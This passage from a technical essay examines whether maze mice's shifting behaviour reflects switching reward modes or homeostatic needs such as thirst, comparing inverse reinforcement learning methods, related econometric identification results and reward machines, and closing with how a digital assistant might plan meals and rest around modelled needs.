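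Nobody records the modes, so the method estimates them along with the rewards, using expectation-maximization. It starts with a guess at the rewards and the table. From that guess, it calculates how probable each mode is at every step of a trip, given the whole trip. It then refits each mode's reward, giving more weight to the steps that probably belong to that mode, and updates the table from the expected number of switches. It repeats these two stages until the estimates settle.

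On the same 200 trips, a model with two modes best balanced fit against number of parameters. In the "thirsty" mode the mouse runs straight to the spout, and in the "tired" mode it returns to the entrance and stays there. In the fitted model, mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than from tired to thirsty. According to the paper, this is because they go home once they have had enough water.

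Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted the held-out trips better than dynamic IRL did, and the paper concludes that goals probably change in steps rather than smoothly. But hierarchical inverse Q-learning can also place the switch at a different moment in each trip, while dynamic IRL gives every trip the same time course. If 200 mice each turned for home abruptly but at different times, their average interest in water would decline smoothly. The two methods also recover rewards from choices in different ways. In a simulated grid, hierarchical inverse Q-learning did better even when each method had only one reward function and so could not switch. Some of its advantage in the maze may therefore come from something other than abrupt changes.

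In *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jha, Geadah and Pillow also used modes with a fixed table of switching probabilities, but they fitted each mouse separately. They left out the first 20 minutes, when the mice were still learning the maze, and did not select similar trips. This gave them 6,600 to 19,000 one-second steps per mouse. Their method, discrete dynamic IRL, also uses expectation-maximization and favors solutions in which modes last and neighboring locations have similar rewards.

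Three modes were usually enough. Every mouse had a water-seeking mode and spent about 30–40% of its time in it. The other two modes covered exploration, and the mice split into two groups of five in how they used them. One group used all three modes about equally. The other explored mainly in one mode and used the third only occasionally. In some of these mice, the third mode gave the highest rewards at junctions, where the mouse may have been deciding which way to go. The earlier methods had found a separate home mode in the selected trips, but this was no longer one of the main results.

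Jha and colleagues call the water-seeking mode a thirst state, but it seems too brief to be one. In one mouse, the probability of staying in the mode from one second to the next was 0.93, so each period in it lasted about 14 seconds on average (1/0.07). The mouse's other transition probabilities imply that the mode returned after about half a minute. Thirst probably doesn't vanish and return that quickly in an animal that has gone without water for up to a day. The mode looks more like a run to the spout, which thirst may have helped to start.

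### Adding place and history

Ke and colleagues call their method SWIRL, short for switching IRL. The probability of switching modes depends on the mouse's location, and the reward within each mode depends on its current and previous locations. They cut the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps, without first selecting similar trips, and fitted the model to 80% of them by expectation-maximization.

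Each of these two additions improved predictions for the remaining sequences. The version with both found water, home and explore modes. Visits to the spout usually came near the end of a water stretch, and visits home near the end of a home stretch. The simpler versions often jumped rapidly between modes, and some of their water stretches included no visit to the spout.

In the water mode, reaching the spout was highly rewarding wherever the mouse came from. In the explore mode, the reward was 1.0 for leaving the spout, 0.4 for staying there, and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. Ke and colleagues point out that leaving makes sense when the spout stays dry for 90 seconds. But a reward that depends on two locations is the same whether the mouse drank 30 seconds ago or an hour ago. Versions that included three or four locations predicted behavior even better, although they divided the recordings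 into nearly the same modes.

PRISM, which Sheng and colleagues published in May 2026, has no fixed limit on how far back it can look. It uses a recurrent neural network, a kind of network that keeps a running summary of its inputs. At each step the network takes in the mouse's location and action, updates the summary, and gives each mode k a weight fₖ. The method then calculates the probability that the step belongs to mode k as

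fₖ πₖ(a|s) / Σⱼ fⱼ πⱼ(a|s),

where πₖ(a|s) is the chance of the mouse's action in that mode. Suppose the network gives weights of 0.6 to water, 0.1 to home and 0.3 to explore, and the mouse turns left. If the chance of a left turn is 0.9 in the water mode, 0.1 in the home mode and 0.3 in the explore mode, the products are 0.54, 0.01 and 0.09. The step then belongs to the water mode with a probability of 0.54/0.64, or 84%.

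The fitting procedure calculates these probabilities for every step, trains the network to match them, and refits each mode's reward to the steps that probably belong to that mode. In the maze, it also penalizes rapid changes of mode. With three modes, PRISM recovered a direct route to the spout, moves towards the entrance, and more diffuse exploration.

### How well PRISM predicts

Sheng and colleagues evaluated PRISM on the same 238 sequences, repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of them and testing it on the rest. They measured the held-out log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the mouse's actual actions. A perfect model would score 0. PRISM scored −0.65, and the version of SWIRL with two locations scored −0.73. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the mouse's actual action was about 52% under PRISM and 48% under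 SWIRL, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions.

The gap is hard to interpret, partly because the longer-history versions of SWIRL would have been stronger baselines. More seriously, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. If a model had one mode that always turned left and another that always turned right, a network given the turn as input could pick the matching mode every time and score perfectly without being able to predict anything. If Sheng and colleagues calculated the test score using the weights this network assigns to the modes, −0.65 exaggerates how well PRISM predicts a mouse's next move. SWIRL does not have this advantage, because its switching probabilities depend only on earlier steps.

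The number of modes is also less certain than the names "water", "home" and "explore" suggest.

| Modes in PRISM | Held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 |
| 2 | −0.76 |
| 3 | −0.65 |
| 4 | −0.59 |
| 5 | −0.55 |
| 6 | −0.52 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three modes because the maze has two obvious destinations and because, in their view, the score levels off from four modes onward. The gains get smaller, but going from four modes to six still adds 0.07, almost as much as PRISM's lead over SWIRL. They also tried a transformer, another kind of network that can use the whole history, but with three modes it scored −0.87, no better than a single reward function. Access to history therefore does not guarantee better predictions.

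### The frustrated agent

Nobody knows the true cause of a switch in the maze, so the maze can't show whether PRISM finds it. Sheng and colleagues therefore also built the simulated agent whose chance of giving up grows with a hidden count of the barriers it has met. The agent crosses a five-by-five grid towards the far corner. When it gives up, it heads back to its start and the count returns to zero.

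The agent meets about 2.9 barriers on average before it gives up. A model with a constant chance of giving up at each barrier would need a chance of about 34% to match this average. That is too high for the first barrier, where the true chance is 15%, and too low for the third, where it is 45%.

PRISM had no access to the counter, but in one example path its estimate of the mode tracked the growing frustration and changed sharply after repeated barriers. Across 1,024 simulated paths, PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood, and that of hierarchical inverse Q-learning was only slightly lower.

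The results for reward recovery were weaker. Sheng and colleagues measured error as how far the behavior implied by each inferred reward fell short under the true reward. For giving up, the error was 5.60 for PRISM, 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning and 6.74 for a method with a single reward. For reaching the goal, the errors were 2.40, 2.51 and 2.06. The single-reward method was best at recovering the goal, although they write in the text of the paper that PRISM had the lowest error for both.

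The hidden cause in this simulation combines a count that builds up gradually with two separate goals. PRISM can learn to track the count from the agent's history, but its design includes the two goals. The simulation therefore can't show what PRISM would output for an agent that has one fixed reward and slowly becomes thirsty.

### Where thirst would have to be

The explanations given with all five methods involve thirst or satiation, but they are more specific than the models. The table lists what can change the reward in each model.

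| Method | What changes the reward | What a drink can do in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Time since the start of the trip | Nothing |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Chance, given the present mode | Nothing |
| Discrete dynamic IRL | Chance, given the present mode | Nothing |
| SWIRL | Chance, given the present mode and location | Nothing beyond the effect of being at the spout |
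| PRISM | The network's summary of past locations and actions | Whatever the network learns about visits to the spout |

The first three models can still fit a mouse that leaves after drinking. If mice usually reach the spout six seconds into a trip, dynamic IRL can reduce the value of water at six seconds. In the models with modes, the fitting procedure can infer a switch from the mouse turning round. But if the spout were empty one night, these models would give the same switching probabilities as on a night with water.

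PRISM comes closest to including thirst, because its network could learn to raise the weight of the water mode as time passes and lower it after a visit to the spout, but the model doesn't require this. The network receives only locations and actions, so it can't directly distinguish a visit that produces water from a visit to a dry spout. It would have to use the time since the previous visit to infer whether a visit produced water.

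Even a perfect record of drinks would affect only the weights on PRISM's modes. Each mode has one fixed reward for the spout, so a very thirsty mouse is more likely to be in the water mode than a slightly thirsty one, but it doesn't value water more once it is there. If the reward function included thirst, the value of water would rise with thirst, and a thirstier mouse would walk farther or give up more exploring to get it.

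### Planning for a mode that never ends

The models also make an unusual assumption about how a mouse plans. In PRISM, the value of action a at location s in mode k is

Qₖ(s, a) = rₖ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′).

The value is the reward now plus the discounted value of the best action at the next location. All later values also use mode k's reward. The equation has no term for the chance that the mode will change, so a mouse acts as if its current mode will last forever, and in the explore mode this means acting as if it will never be thirsty again.

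A mouse that took switches into account would use something like

Qₖ(s, a) = rₖ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) Σⱼ p(j|k) maxₐ′ Qⱼ(s′, a′),

where p(j|k) is the probability of moving from mode k to mode j. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning and discrete dynamic IRL already estimate these probabilities, but they use them only to work out which mode the mouse is in. They leave them out of the mouse's plans. SWIRL also solves each mode separately. PRISM would have a harder time adding the missing term, since the mouse would have to predict what the network will do with locations it has not yet visited.

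Jha and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and consider it plausible that an animal plans according to its present internal state. Dynamic IRL has no modes, but it similarly treats the present reward as if it will last. Its designers considered letting the mouse plan with its future rewards, but decided against it because the calculation would be slower and they did not know which version was closer to what mice do.

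Assuming that a mouse allows for mode switches can greatly reduce the weight it gives to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.97, the value in PRISM, and a 7% chance that the mode ends at each step, a mouse that ignores switching gives a reward ten steps away 74% of its full weight (0.97¹⁰). If the reward is worth nothing once the mode has ended, a mouse that allows for switching gives it only 36% (0.97¹⁰ × 0.93¹⁰).

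Assuming that a mode will last forever can also lead a method to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a mouse can spend 20 steps exploring either a part of the maze near the spout, for a reward of 0.9 per step, or a distant part, for 1 per step. It will be thirsty afterwards, and the walk back from the distant part takes ten extra steps, each of which subtracts 0.5. The distant part offers 2 more units of reward, but the extra walk subtracts 5, so a mouse that expects to be thirsty stays near the spout. A method that assumes the explore mode will never end must conclude that the mouse finds the nearby part more interesting. The value of 0.7 that SWIRL gives to reaching the spout in explore mode might partly reflect this foresight, although mice may also just like to check the spout.

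The switching models do not allow for planning around a future change in internal state. Rats plan this way when they warm themselves before an expected dose of ethanol, and people partly do so when they choose a snack for next week.

### Does better prediction mean separate goals?

A model with one reward for each location predicts these mice's behavior less accurately than models that let the reward change or that take history into account. This is strong evidence that a mouse's present location is not enough to predict its next move, but weaker evidence that the mouse has several reward functions, because history can improve predictions for other reasons.

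The modes that a switching model finds may reflect a mouse's direction of travel rather than its goals. The maze branches like a tree, so a mouse that reaches a dead end has to come back the way it came. Suppose a mouse has no goals but tends to keep going in the same direction. Telling whether it is on its way in or out requires knowing its previous location as well as its current one. A model with one mode for moving deeper into the maze and another for moving towards the entrance would fit this mouse well, and a researcher might easily name the modes "explore" and "home".

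The spout's 90-second delay also gives a mouse reason to leave and come back later, however thirsty it is. A model that includes the recent past could predict this leaving and returning without representing any change in what the mouse wants.

Behavior driven by a graded need can still look like a set of modes, as it did for the mouse in the four-step example, so finding two clear modes does not rule out such a need. PRISM's steady improvement with more modes could come from dividing a continuous quantity into finer steps, but the extra modes could equally be capturing more goals or habits.

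The maze mice may have had a discrete, persistent goal state like the one Richman and colleagues described, thirst that changed gradually, or both.

Testing the models on held-out sequences does little to separate these possibilities, because those sequences come from the same ten mice on the same nights as the rest of the data. All the mice were short of water and used a spout with the same 90-second delay. A model can learn the usual rhythm of drinking and exploring under these conditions without capturing how a drink affects the mouse.

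## Can a hidden need be told apart from a switching reward?

Recording more nights in the same maze won't show whether the mice have one reward function or several, because either account can fit the choices that the other predicts. An experimenter can tell them apart by doing something that would change a need but not which reward function is active.

### Translating each account into the other

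Turning a switching reward into a fixed one takes a single step. If rₖ(s, a) is the reward in mode k, define

r(s, k, a) = rₖ(s, a).

This function stays fixed while its input k changes according to the table of switching probabilities. An exact translation also has to preserve the agent's expectations, which in the maze models include the mouse's mistaken belief that k never changes.

A hidden need can also be rewritten as a switching reward. If thirst is measured in whole units from 0 to 10, the switching reward has eleven modes, each with the reward that applies at that level of thirst. It matches the hidden need exactly, provided that drinking can change the mode. If thirst varies continuously, adding modes can make the match as close as desired.

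Modes can reproduce the timing of a need even when drinking has no effect on when they change. Suppose thirst makes a mouse drink once every 50 steps. A single "not thirsty" mode with a 2% chance of ending at each step gives the right average gap between drinks, but with a standard deviation of about 50 steps. Ten such modes in a fixed order, each with a 20% chance per step of giving way to the next, keep the average at 50 and reduce the standard deviation to 14. With 50 modes that each last exactly one step, every gap is 50 steps long. This last model only counts steps, but it would perfectly fit a month of undisturbed recordings.

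Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) present a still more flexible method in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*. They model behavior as a mixture of shared patterns, or motifs, whose weights can change smoothly over time, and show that the right weights can reproduce any Boltzmann policy. The method doesn't tie the weights to what the animal has consumed, so it could describe either a mouse with a hidden need or one whose reward switches.

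The two accounts therefore make different predictions only if a researcher restricts how the hidden variable changes. A simple need follows

h′ = h + c − u,

where c is the water the body loses in one step and u is the water the animal takes in. A simple Markov mode changes with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present mode, whatever the animal has drunk.

### What choices leave open

Economists have studied the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. They infer what people value from a series of decisions, assuming that people plan ahead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this work with IRL and show that the two fields have reached nearly the same equations.

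Dynamic discrete choice models explain random-looking behavior by assuming that people always take the best option, but that the researcher can't see everything that affects which option is best. Much of IRL instead gives the agent an extra reward for keeping its choices varied. Under the standard assumptions, both explanations lead to the Boltzmann formula, so variable choices don't show that anything is hidden.

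Choices alone don't determine the reward, even if the researcher sees the whole state and knows how actions change it. A maze with 127 locations and four actions at each has 508 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities supply only 381 independent numbers, because the four probabilities at each location add up to 1, so the researcher has to assume one more number per location. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each reward to the logarithm of the action's probability always fits perfectly. For an animal that turns towards water on 32% of its visits to a fork, this gives a reward of −1.14 for turning towards water and −0.39 for taking the other path, which only restates how often the animal chose each.

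To recover rewards from choices, economists often fix the reward of one action in every state. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, a reader who quits for good gets a reward of zero. Fixing the reward of resting this way would be a mistake for an animal with homeostatic rewards, because that reward changes with the animal's deficit. If drive is the squared deficit and the body loses one unit of water per step, a rest that takes the deficit from 1 to 2 has a reward of −3, and a rest that takes it from 2 to 3 has a reward of −5. A researcher who set both to zero could still fit every choice, but would recover the wrong rewards and might mispredict behavior in new conditions.

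Observing behavior under new conditions can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments identifies its reward up to a constant, as long as actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. The proof doesn't cover a hidden need, but it suggests changing what an action does to the body and watching how behavior responds.

### Doubling the portion

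Suppose a mouse starts drinking when its thirst reaches 12 units and stops when it reaches 0. Each portion of water removes one unit, so a drinking bout lasts 12 portions. A second mouse has a "water" mode that has a 1/12 chance of ending after each portion, so its bouts also last 12 portions on average. An experimenter then doubles the size of every portion.

| | Threshold need | Markov mode |
|---|---|---|
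| Portions per bout, normal size | 12 | 12 on average |
| Portions per bout, double size | 6 | 12 on average |
| Water per bout, normal size | 12 units | 12 units on average |
| Water per bout, double size | 12 units | 24 units on average |

The mouse with a need takes about half as many portions. The ratio isn't exactly one half because thirst keeps rising while the mouse drinks. If thirst rises by 0.1 units in the time one portion takes, the bouts last about 13.3 and 6.3 portions.

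The difference should be easy to detect. Bouts under the Markov mode vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 11.5 portions, but the average of 50 bouts has a standard error of only about 1.6.

The test can still give a misleading result if the double portion takes longer to drink. Suppose the chance of leaving the water mode depends on time, and the mode lasts 60 seconds on average. If a normal portion takes 5 seconds and a double one takes 10, the average bout falls from 12 portions to 6 even though thirst plays no part. The experimenter must therefore keep the time per portion the same. The mouse may also stay at the spout longer because a larger portion is a larger reward, which would hide some of the effect of thirst.

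A need can also influence choices without ending each bout. In the model that Richman and colleagues fitted to their mice, 16 normal portions reduce thirst by about a tenth and 16 double portions by about a fifth. Neither reduction would change the chance of leaving very much, so bouts could stay almost as long when portions are doubled. The session total is then more informative than bout length. Thirst should make a mouse stop drinking for the session after roughly half as many portions, whereas a pure Markov mode would make it drink twice as much water in the same number of bouts. No mouse could drink that much for days, so a pure Markov mode is a more believable explanation of behavior over minutes than over whole days.

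Researchers would learn most by fitting each model only to bouts with normal portions, then predicting the bouts with double portions before looking at them. Rawat and Rust describe a precedent from 2006, when Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior.

### Other ways to change or measure a need

Preloading means giving an animal some of what it needs before or during a test, like the water that went straight to the mouse's stomach in the four-step example. If the mouse with the threshold receives 6 units of water through a tube just after it starts to drink, its bout should be 6 portions shorter. The preload would not affect a Markov mode. The experiment needs a comparison group that receives the same volume of a fluid that doesn't relieve thirst, because a full stomach alone might stop a mouse drinking.

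An experimenter can change an unrelated need instead. If m is above 1 in the drive formula, a mouse that becomes thirstier during a meal should work less hard for its next mouthful. If each mode has its own reward, thirst may end the meal, but it shouldn't reduce the mouse's effort while the food mode lasts. Finding no drop in effort would not rule out a hidden need, because m might be 1.

Time spent at the food would be a poor substitute for effort as a measure of the food's value. Yoshida and colleagues note that an agent with several needs has to divide its time between a resource it has found and the search for others. A thirsty mouse may leave its food to look for water even if the food is worth as much to it as before.

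Devaluation makes an outcome less valuable without changing the need. For example, if one flavor of water is paired with illness, a thirsty mouse should avoid that flavor but still look for plain water. Most of the maze models attach reward to the spout's location, so a model fitted before the illness would still predict visits to the spout. However, this test distinguishes wanting water from wanting to be in a place, and a mode's reward could also depend on flavor. A mouse that kept visiting the spout might also be relying on an outdated estimate, like the rats that pressed for pellets when they were no longer hungry.

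By measuring needs directly, a researcher can test whether a mode helps explain a mouse's choices beyond what its needs explain. The researcher compares moments when the mouse has the same measured thirst and hunger and the same options. If its last choice still predicts its next one, as it did in Richman and colleagues' experiment, needs alone do not explain its choices.

Measurements can also show whether a method finds the right hidden variable. A researcher could record thirst, leave it out when fitting the model, and then compare it with the variable the model infers, much as Benac and colleagues hid measurements in their cancer simulator. In that simulator, the month of treatment explained much of what the expert did. A need that rises steadily is easy to confuse with elapsed time, so recordings are most useful when drinks come at irregular times.

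### Before a dry journey

Planning offers another test. Suppose a mouse at its set point is about to cross a dry area in three stages, each using one unit of water. It can drink past its set point before it leaves. Drive is the squared distance from the set point, and γ is 0.9.

| Extra units drunk | Drive before leaving | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
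| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.6 |

The extra unit is unpleasant now, but it more than halves the total, so a mouse that knows how its thirst will develop drinks one unit before it leaves. A mouse that is in an "explore" mode and treats it as permanent has no use for water, so it leaves without drinking.

A mouse whose reward switches between modes might know that they change. Before a journey, it would expect to want water on the way and could choose a route that passes a spout. But it would have no reason to drink early, because drinking now does not make the water mode less likely to return. So a detour past water shows foresight, and drinking in advance also suggests that the animal treats water as something its body can store.

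| Agent | Drinks before a dry journey | Chooses a route with water |
|---|---|---|
| Has a need and plans ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Has a need but considers only its present state | No | No |
| Has modes and expects them to change | No | Yes |
| Starts in an explore mode and treats it as permanent | No | No |

A mouse that leaves without drinking might have a need but not look far enough ahead. If it considers only the first stage, the discounted sums are 0.9 without the extra drink and 1 with it, so it doesn't drink. If it considers two stages, the sums are 4.1 without the drink and 1.8 with it, so it drinks. A failure to prepare is therefore weak evidence about the reward unless we also estimate how far ahead the mouse plans. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) introduces a method that infers both rewards and planning depth for people,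 and lets the depth vary with the situation.

The test also requires the mouse to know that it will find no water on the journey. Rawat and Rust warn that most methods assume, perhaps wrongly, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. And a mouse that has made the same trip many times may drink beforehand out of habit. In a cleaner test, the mouse would first learn that an area has no water, and only later would the experimenter open a door to that area from the place where the mouse drinks.

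### Workers and shoppers

Economists can rarely change people's needs in a laboratory, so they look for the same distinction in records of what people do. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, considers two reasons why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Unemployment may change people, for example because they miss out on work experience, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in ways that nobody has measured, so that a past spell of unemployment only shows who was already at risk, which he calls spurious state dependence. The difference matters for policy because a temporary jobs program has lasting benefits only if unemployment itself does lasting harm.

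Spurious dependence can look strong. Suppose half of a population works in 90% of years and the other half in 10%, and working in one year has no effect on whether anyone works in later years. A person who worked last year then has an 82% chance of working this year, compared with 18% for someone who did not.

Heckman explains the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means that the event happens. In the first two versions, the urns never change, and people have either identical urns or different ones. In the third, drawing a red ball adds more red balls. In the fourth, someone replaces a random part of each urn after every draw, whatever color was drawn. This last urn is very close to a Markov mode. A need is like the third urn in reverse, since each drink removes red balls and time puts them back.

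The order of a few choices is enough to test whether a mouse's chance of drinking stays the same from one choice to the next. If it does, and the mouse drinks twice in four choices, all six possible orders are equally likely, however much the mouse likes water. The two drinks are adjacent in three of those orders. Satiation would make adjacent drinks occur less than half the time, and a lasting water mode would make them occur more than half the time. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) develops a much more general form of this idea. It derives summaries of each person's record that remove the person's permanent tendencies from the calculation, and shows how many periods of data the comparison needs.

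A departure from one half doesn't show what caused it. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) makes this point about a similar test, where a rejection could result from true state dependence, lasting random influences, or people changing type. In the mouse, satiation and a lasting mode could even cancel each other out, leaving the figure for adjacent drinks at exactly one half.

Heckman found signs of more than one process in married women's employment. Past work made present work more likely for women beyond their childbearing years, even after allowing for hidden differences between women, but the effect was weak for younger women. The hidden influences also faded over time, and methods that didn't handle them properly greatly exaggerated the effect of past work. A mouse could likewise have both a need and a mode, and a model that included only one would attribute the other's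 effects to it.

The stock of food and other goods that a household keeps at home is a closer parallel to thirst. Suppose a household uses one bottle of detergent a week. Every fourth week the price drops by 20%, and the household buys four bottles then and none in the other three weeks. A permanent discount might not change how much detergent the household uses, but a researcher who sees only purchases might conclude that a small discount quadruples demand.

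In *Sales and Consumer Inventory* (2002), Hendel and Nevo derived predictions from a model of household stockpiling and tested them on two years of household purchases. The data supported the model, and Hendel and Nevo warned that ignoring stocks might exaggerate sensitivity to price by a factor of two to six. In *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* (2006), they estimated a full model of how households plan their purchases. Ignoring stocks made the response to a product's own price look 30% larger than it was, a substantial error but much smaller than the earlier warning suggested.

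The researchers can't see a household's stock, but they know that purchases add to it and use reduces it. Sales also create natural variation in how much households buy. Other things being equal, a household that has just bought four bottles should wait longer before its next purchase than one that has bought two. If households instead went in and out of a "buying" mode by chance, the amount bought would not affect the wait.

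### When can researchers recover the hidden variable?

Knowing the rule in advance is a strong assumption. In *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, Hu and Shum (2008) study when the data alone are enough to recover the rule. Their hidden variable can depend on its own previous value and on the previous observations, so it could be a need or a mode. They prove that, under certain conditions, five consecutive observations of each individual determine how the hidden and observed variables change together. Four are enough if the rules stay the same over time. The proof assumes unlimited data from many independent individuals, far more than ten mice can provide.

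One condition is that the hidden variable's previous value affects the current observation only through the variable's current value and the previous observation. Thirst should meet this condition, because a mouse acts on how thirsty it is now. The hidden variable must also change how each observation depends on the one before it.

The hardest condition for thirst to meet is that later observations must carry enough information about it. Two different distributions of thirst must never produce the same distribution of what the researcher sees next. Hu and Shum note that a continuous hidden variable fails this condition if the researcher observes only discrete variables. Thirst is continuous, and the maze models use only discrete locations and actions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher could recover thirst from them. Adding a continuous measurement that depends on thirst,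 such as the mouse's running speed or how much it drinks, could help. Treating thirst as a few discrete levels could also help, because the theorem has a version for discrete hidden variables.

Hu and Shum illustrate the conditions with a study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus depot and decided when to replace engines. The researcher sees the replacements and each engine's mileage. Suppose a hidden factor affects only how much Zurcher gains by keeping an old engine. After a replacement, mileage restarts at zero and grows the same way whatever the factor's value, so the condition fails. If the factor instead changes how quickly mileage builds up, as road conditions might, later mileage carries information about the factor and the conditions hold.

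Thirst that affects only the reward for drinking resembles the factor that affects only Zurcher's gains. Recovery may still be possible when the conditions aren't met, since a researcher can add assumptions such as the drive formula or a known rate of water loss. The conclusions then depend on those assumptions.

The theorem is no better for identifying permanent differences in taste. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) notes that Hu and Shum's result requires types of individual to differ in how their observed state changes, as well as in their choices. The theorem therefore can't be used to tell apart two mice that differ only in how much they like water, if their locations and actions affect what happens next in the same way.

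Even when the method works, it recovers the hidden variable without natural units. Hu and Shum set its scale separately for each observed situation, so a value of 3 at the spout and a value of 3 at home may not mean the same level of thirst. A researcher must link the scales before concluding that a drink lowered thirst by a given amount.

Recovering the reward takes further assumptions. Hu and Shum fix the reward of one action at zero in every state and assume that the discount factor and the distribution of random influences on choice are known. Rawat and Rust report that, in practice, economists usually assume hidden influences do not persist from one period to the next, which rules out thirst. They add that methods without this assumption still require heavy computation.

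### Rewards with a finite memory

Besides a need or a mode, another possible description is a reward machine, a small table with a finite memory of past events. At each step, the event and the current memory state determine the reward and the next memory state. In one of the simulated tasks that Topper and colleagues use, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without running into decorations. Arriving at the office earns a reward only if the memory records that the agent has picked up coffee.

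Once the state includes the machine's memory, standard methods apply. Topper and colleagues infer the machine from behavior alone. Their algorithm starts with a random table and works out which memory state the table implies at each step of the demonstrations. It then calculates how probable the agent's actions would be if it were pursuing the table's rewards. The algorithm changes a few entries at random and keeps changes that improve the result. It also keeps some that don't, so that it can escape a poor solution, but does this less often as the search goes on. It favors tables in which most events leave the memory unchanged and earn no reward.

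Topper and colleagues tested the inferred machines by training a new agent on each one. In the coffee task, the new agent earned 0.68 on average and the demonstrator 0.55. In a version where strong coffee is worth 2 and weak coffee 1, the new agent earned 2.0 and the demonstrator 1.37. The demonstrators were deliberately noisy, so an agent with the right goal could outperform them. The inferred rewards led to good behavior in the same setting, but an agent trained on a different machine could have earned as much. The researchers also told the algorithm how many memory states to use and which reward values were possible.

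A reward machine can exactly represent a need that has a limited number of levels. For the mouse that drinks, walks twice and drinks again, the machine needs three memory states, one for each level of thirst. The table caps thirst at 2, which doesn't change the mouse's best behavior.

| Thirst in memory | Reward for a drink | Thirst after a drink | Reward for a walk | Thirst after a walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
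| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

The coffee machine has the same form, but its memory records progress on a task, not a need. Neither waiting nor delivering coffee brings the agent closer to a set point. In Topper and colleagues' task, an agent that gets wet can dry itself with a towel before it recharges. This case is harder because being dry resembles a set point. However, drying off is useful only because it lets the agent earn a reward by recharging, whereas under homeostatic reward, returning to a set point is rewarding in itself.

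A reward machine also differs from a Markov mode in that the same events always lead it to the same memory state. If a mouse switches from food to water at different moments after identical histories, a reward machine can explain the difference only as noise in the mouse's actions.

If no rule connects the table's entries, the number of possible tables quickly becomes too large to search as memory states are added. With three memory states, two events and four possible rewards, there are about 3 million tables, counting separately those that differ only in how the states are numbered. With 50 memory states, there are about 10²³⁰. The rule h′ = h + c − u replaces all the entries that describe how thirst changes.

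The rule for thirst also covers events absent from the data. Suppose a researcher fits a reward machine to data from the mouse that takes 12 portions per bout, then doubles the size of each portion. If the researcher records a double portion as an ordinary drink, the machine still predicts 12 portions. If the researcher records it as a new kind of event, the machine's table has no entry for it. When the other entries follow the rule for thirst, the researcher can fill in the missing one by subtracting two units instead of one, and the machine then predicts a bout of six portions.

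## What should an assistant do if wants follow needs?

Rules for how needs change also matter for acting on predictions, as a digital assistant must when it plans a person's meals, work and rest.

### One day with three assistants

In an example with invented numbers, Mara finishes breakfast at 8:00 with hunger and fatigue both at 0. Hunger rises by 1 per hour, and a meal returns it to 0. Fatigue rises by 1 for each hour of work and falls by 2 for each hour of rest. She has a meeting from 12:00 to 3:00 and can't eat or rest during it. She follows every suggestion her assistant makes.

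The first assistant has learned Mara's average preference, and because she works most hours of the day, it always suggests work. The second serves whichever goal seems active, suggesting food or rest only once hunger or fatigue has reached 4. The third models how hunger and fatigue change and checks her calendar.

| Time | Average preference | Active goal | Model of needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Work | Work | Work |
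| 11:00 | Work | Work | Meal, then rest |
| 12:00 | Meeting | Meeting | Meeting |
| 3:00 | Work | Meal, then rest | Meal, then rest |
| 4:00 | Work | Rest | Work |
| 5:00 | Work | Work | Work |
| Hours worked by 6:00 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest hunger | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Highest fatigue | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The second assistant notices both needs at noon, just as the meeting begins and it can no longer do anything about them. The third gets the same eight hours of work done with much less hunger and fatigue, though it uses an extra meal. A better version of the first assistant would learn that Mara usually eats at noon, which would work on most days but not on this one.

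The third assistant does worse if its model is wrong. If Mara had a large breakfast at 10:00, she won't want lunch at 11:00, and an assistant that waits for signs of hunger would serve her better. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) notes that a calendar may show a scheduling conflict but carry little information about motivation, which an assistant has to infer from reports or behavior. The third assistant can find the meeting in Mara's calendar, but it should probably ask her about her hunger.

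The assistant also has to know how long an answer stays valid. *Vision* (2026) suggests that assistants remember which questions a user has answered and avoid repeating them unless there is evidence that the preference has changed. This is sensible for "Do you eat meat?", but the answer to "Are you hungry?" goes out of date within hours, so the passing of time is enough reason to ask again.

### Counting the thirst as well as the relief

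An assistant with a good model of needs can still do harm if it has learned the wrong reward. Suppose Mara isn't thirsty, and her assistant controls when she gets water. If it waits, her thirst rises from 0 to 1, and a drink at the next step brings it back to 0. The homeostatic reward is −1 for the rise and +1 for the relief, which comes one step later, so the total is

−1 + γ.

With γ = 0.9, this is −0.1. Bringing the water early enough to prevent the thirst scores 0, which is better.

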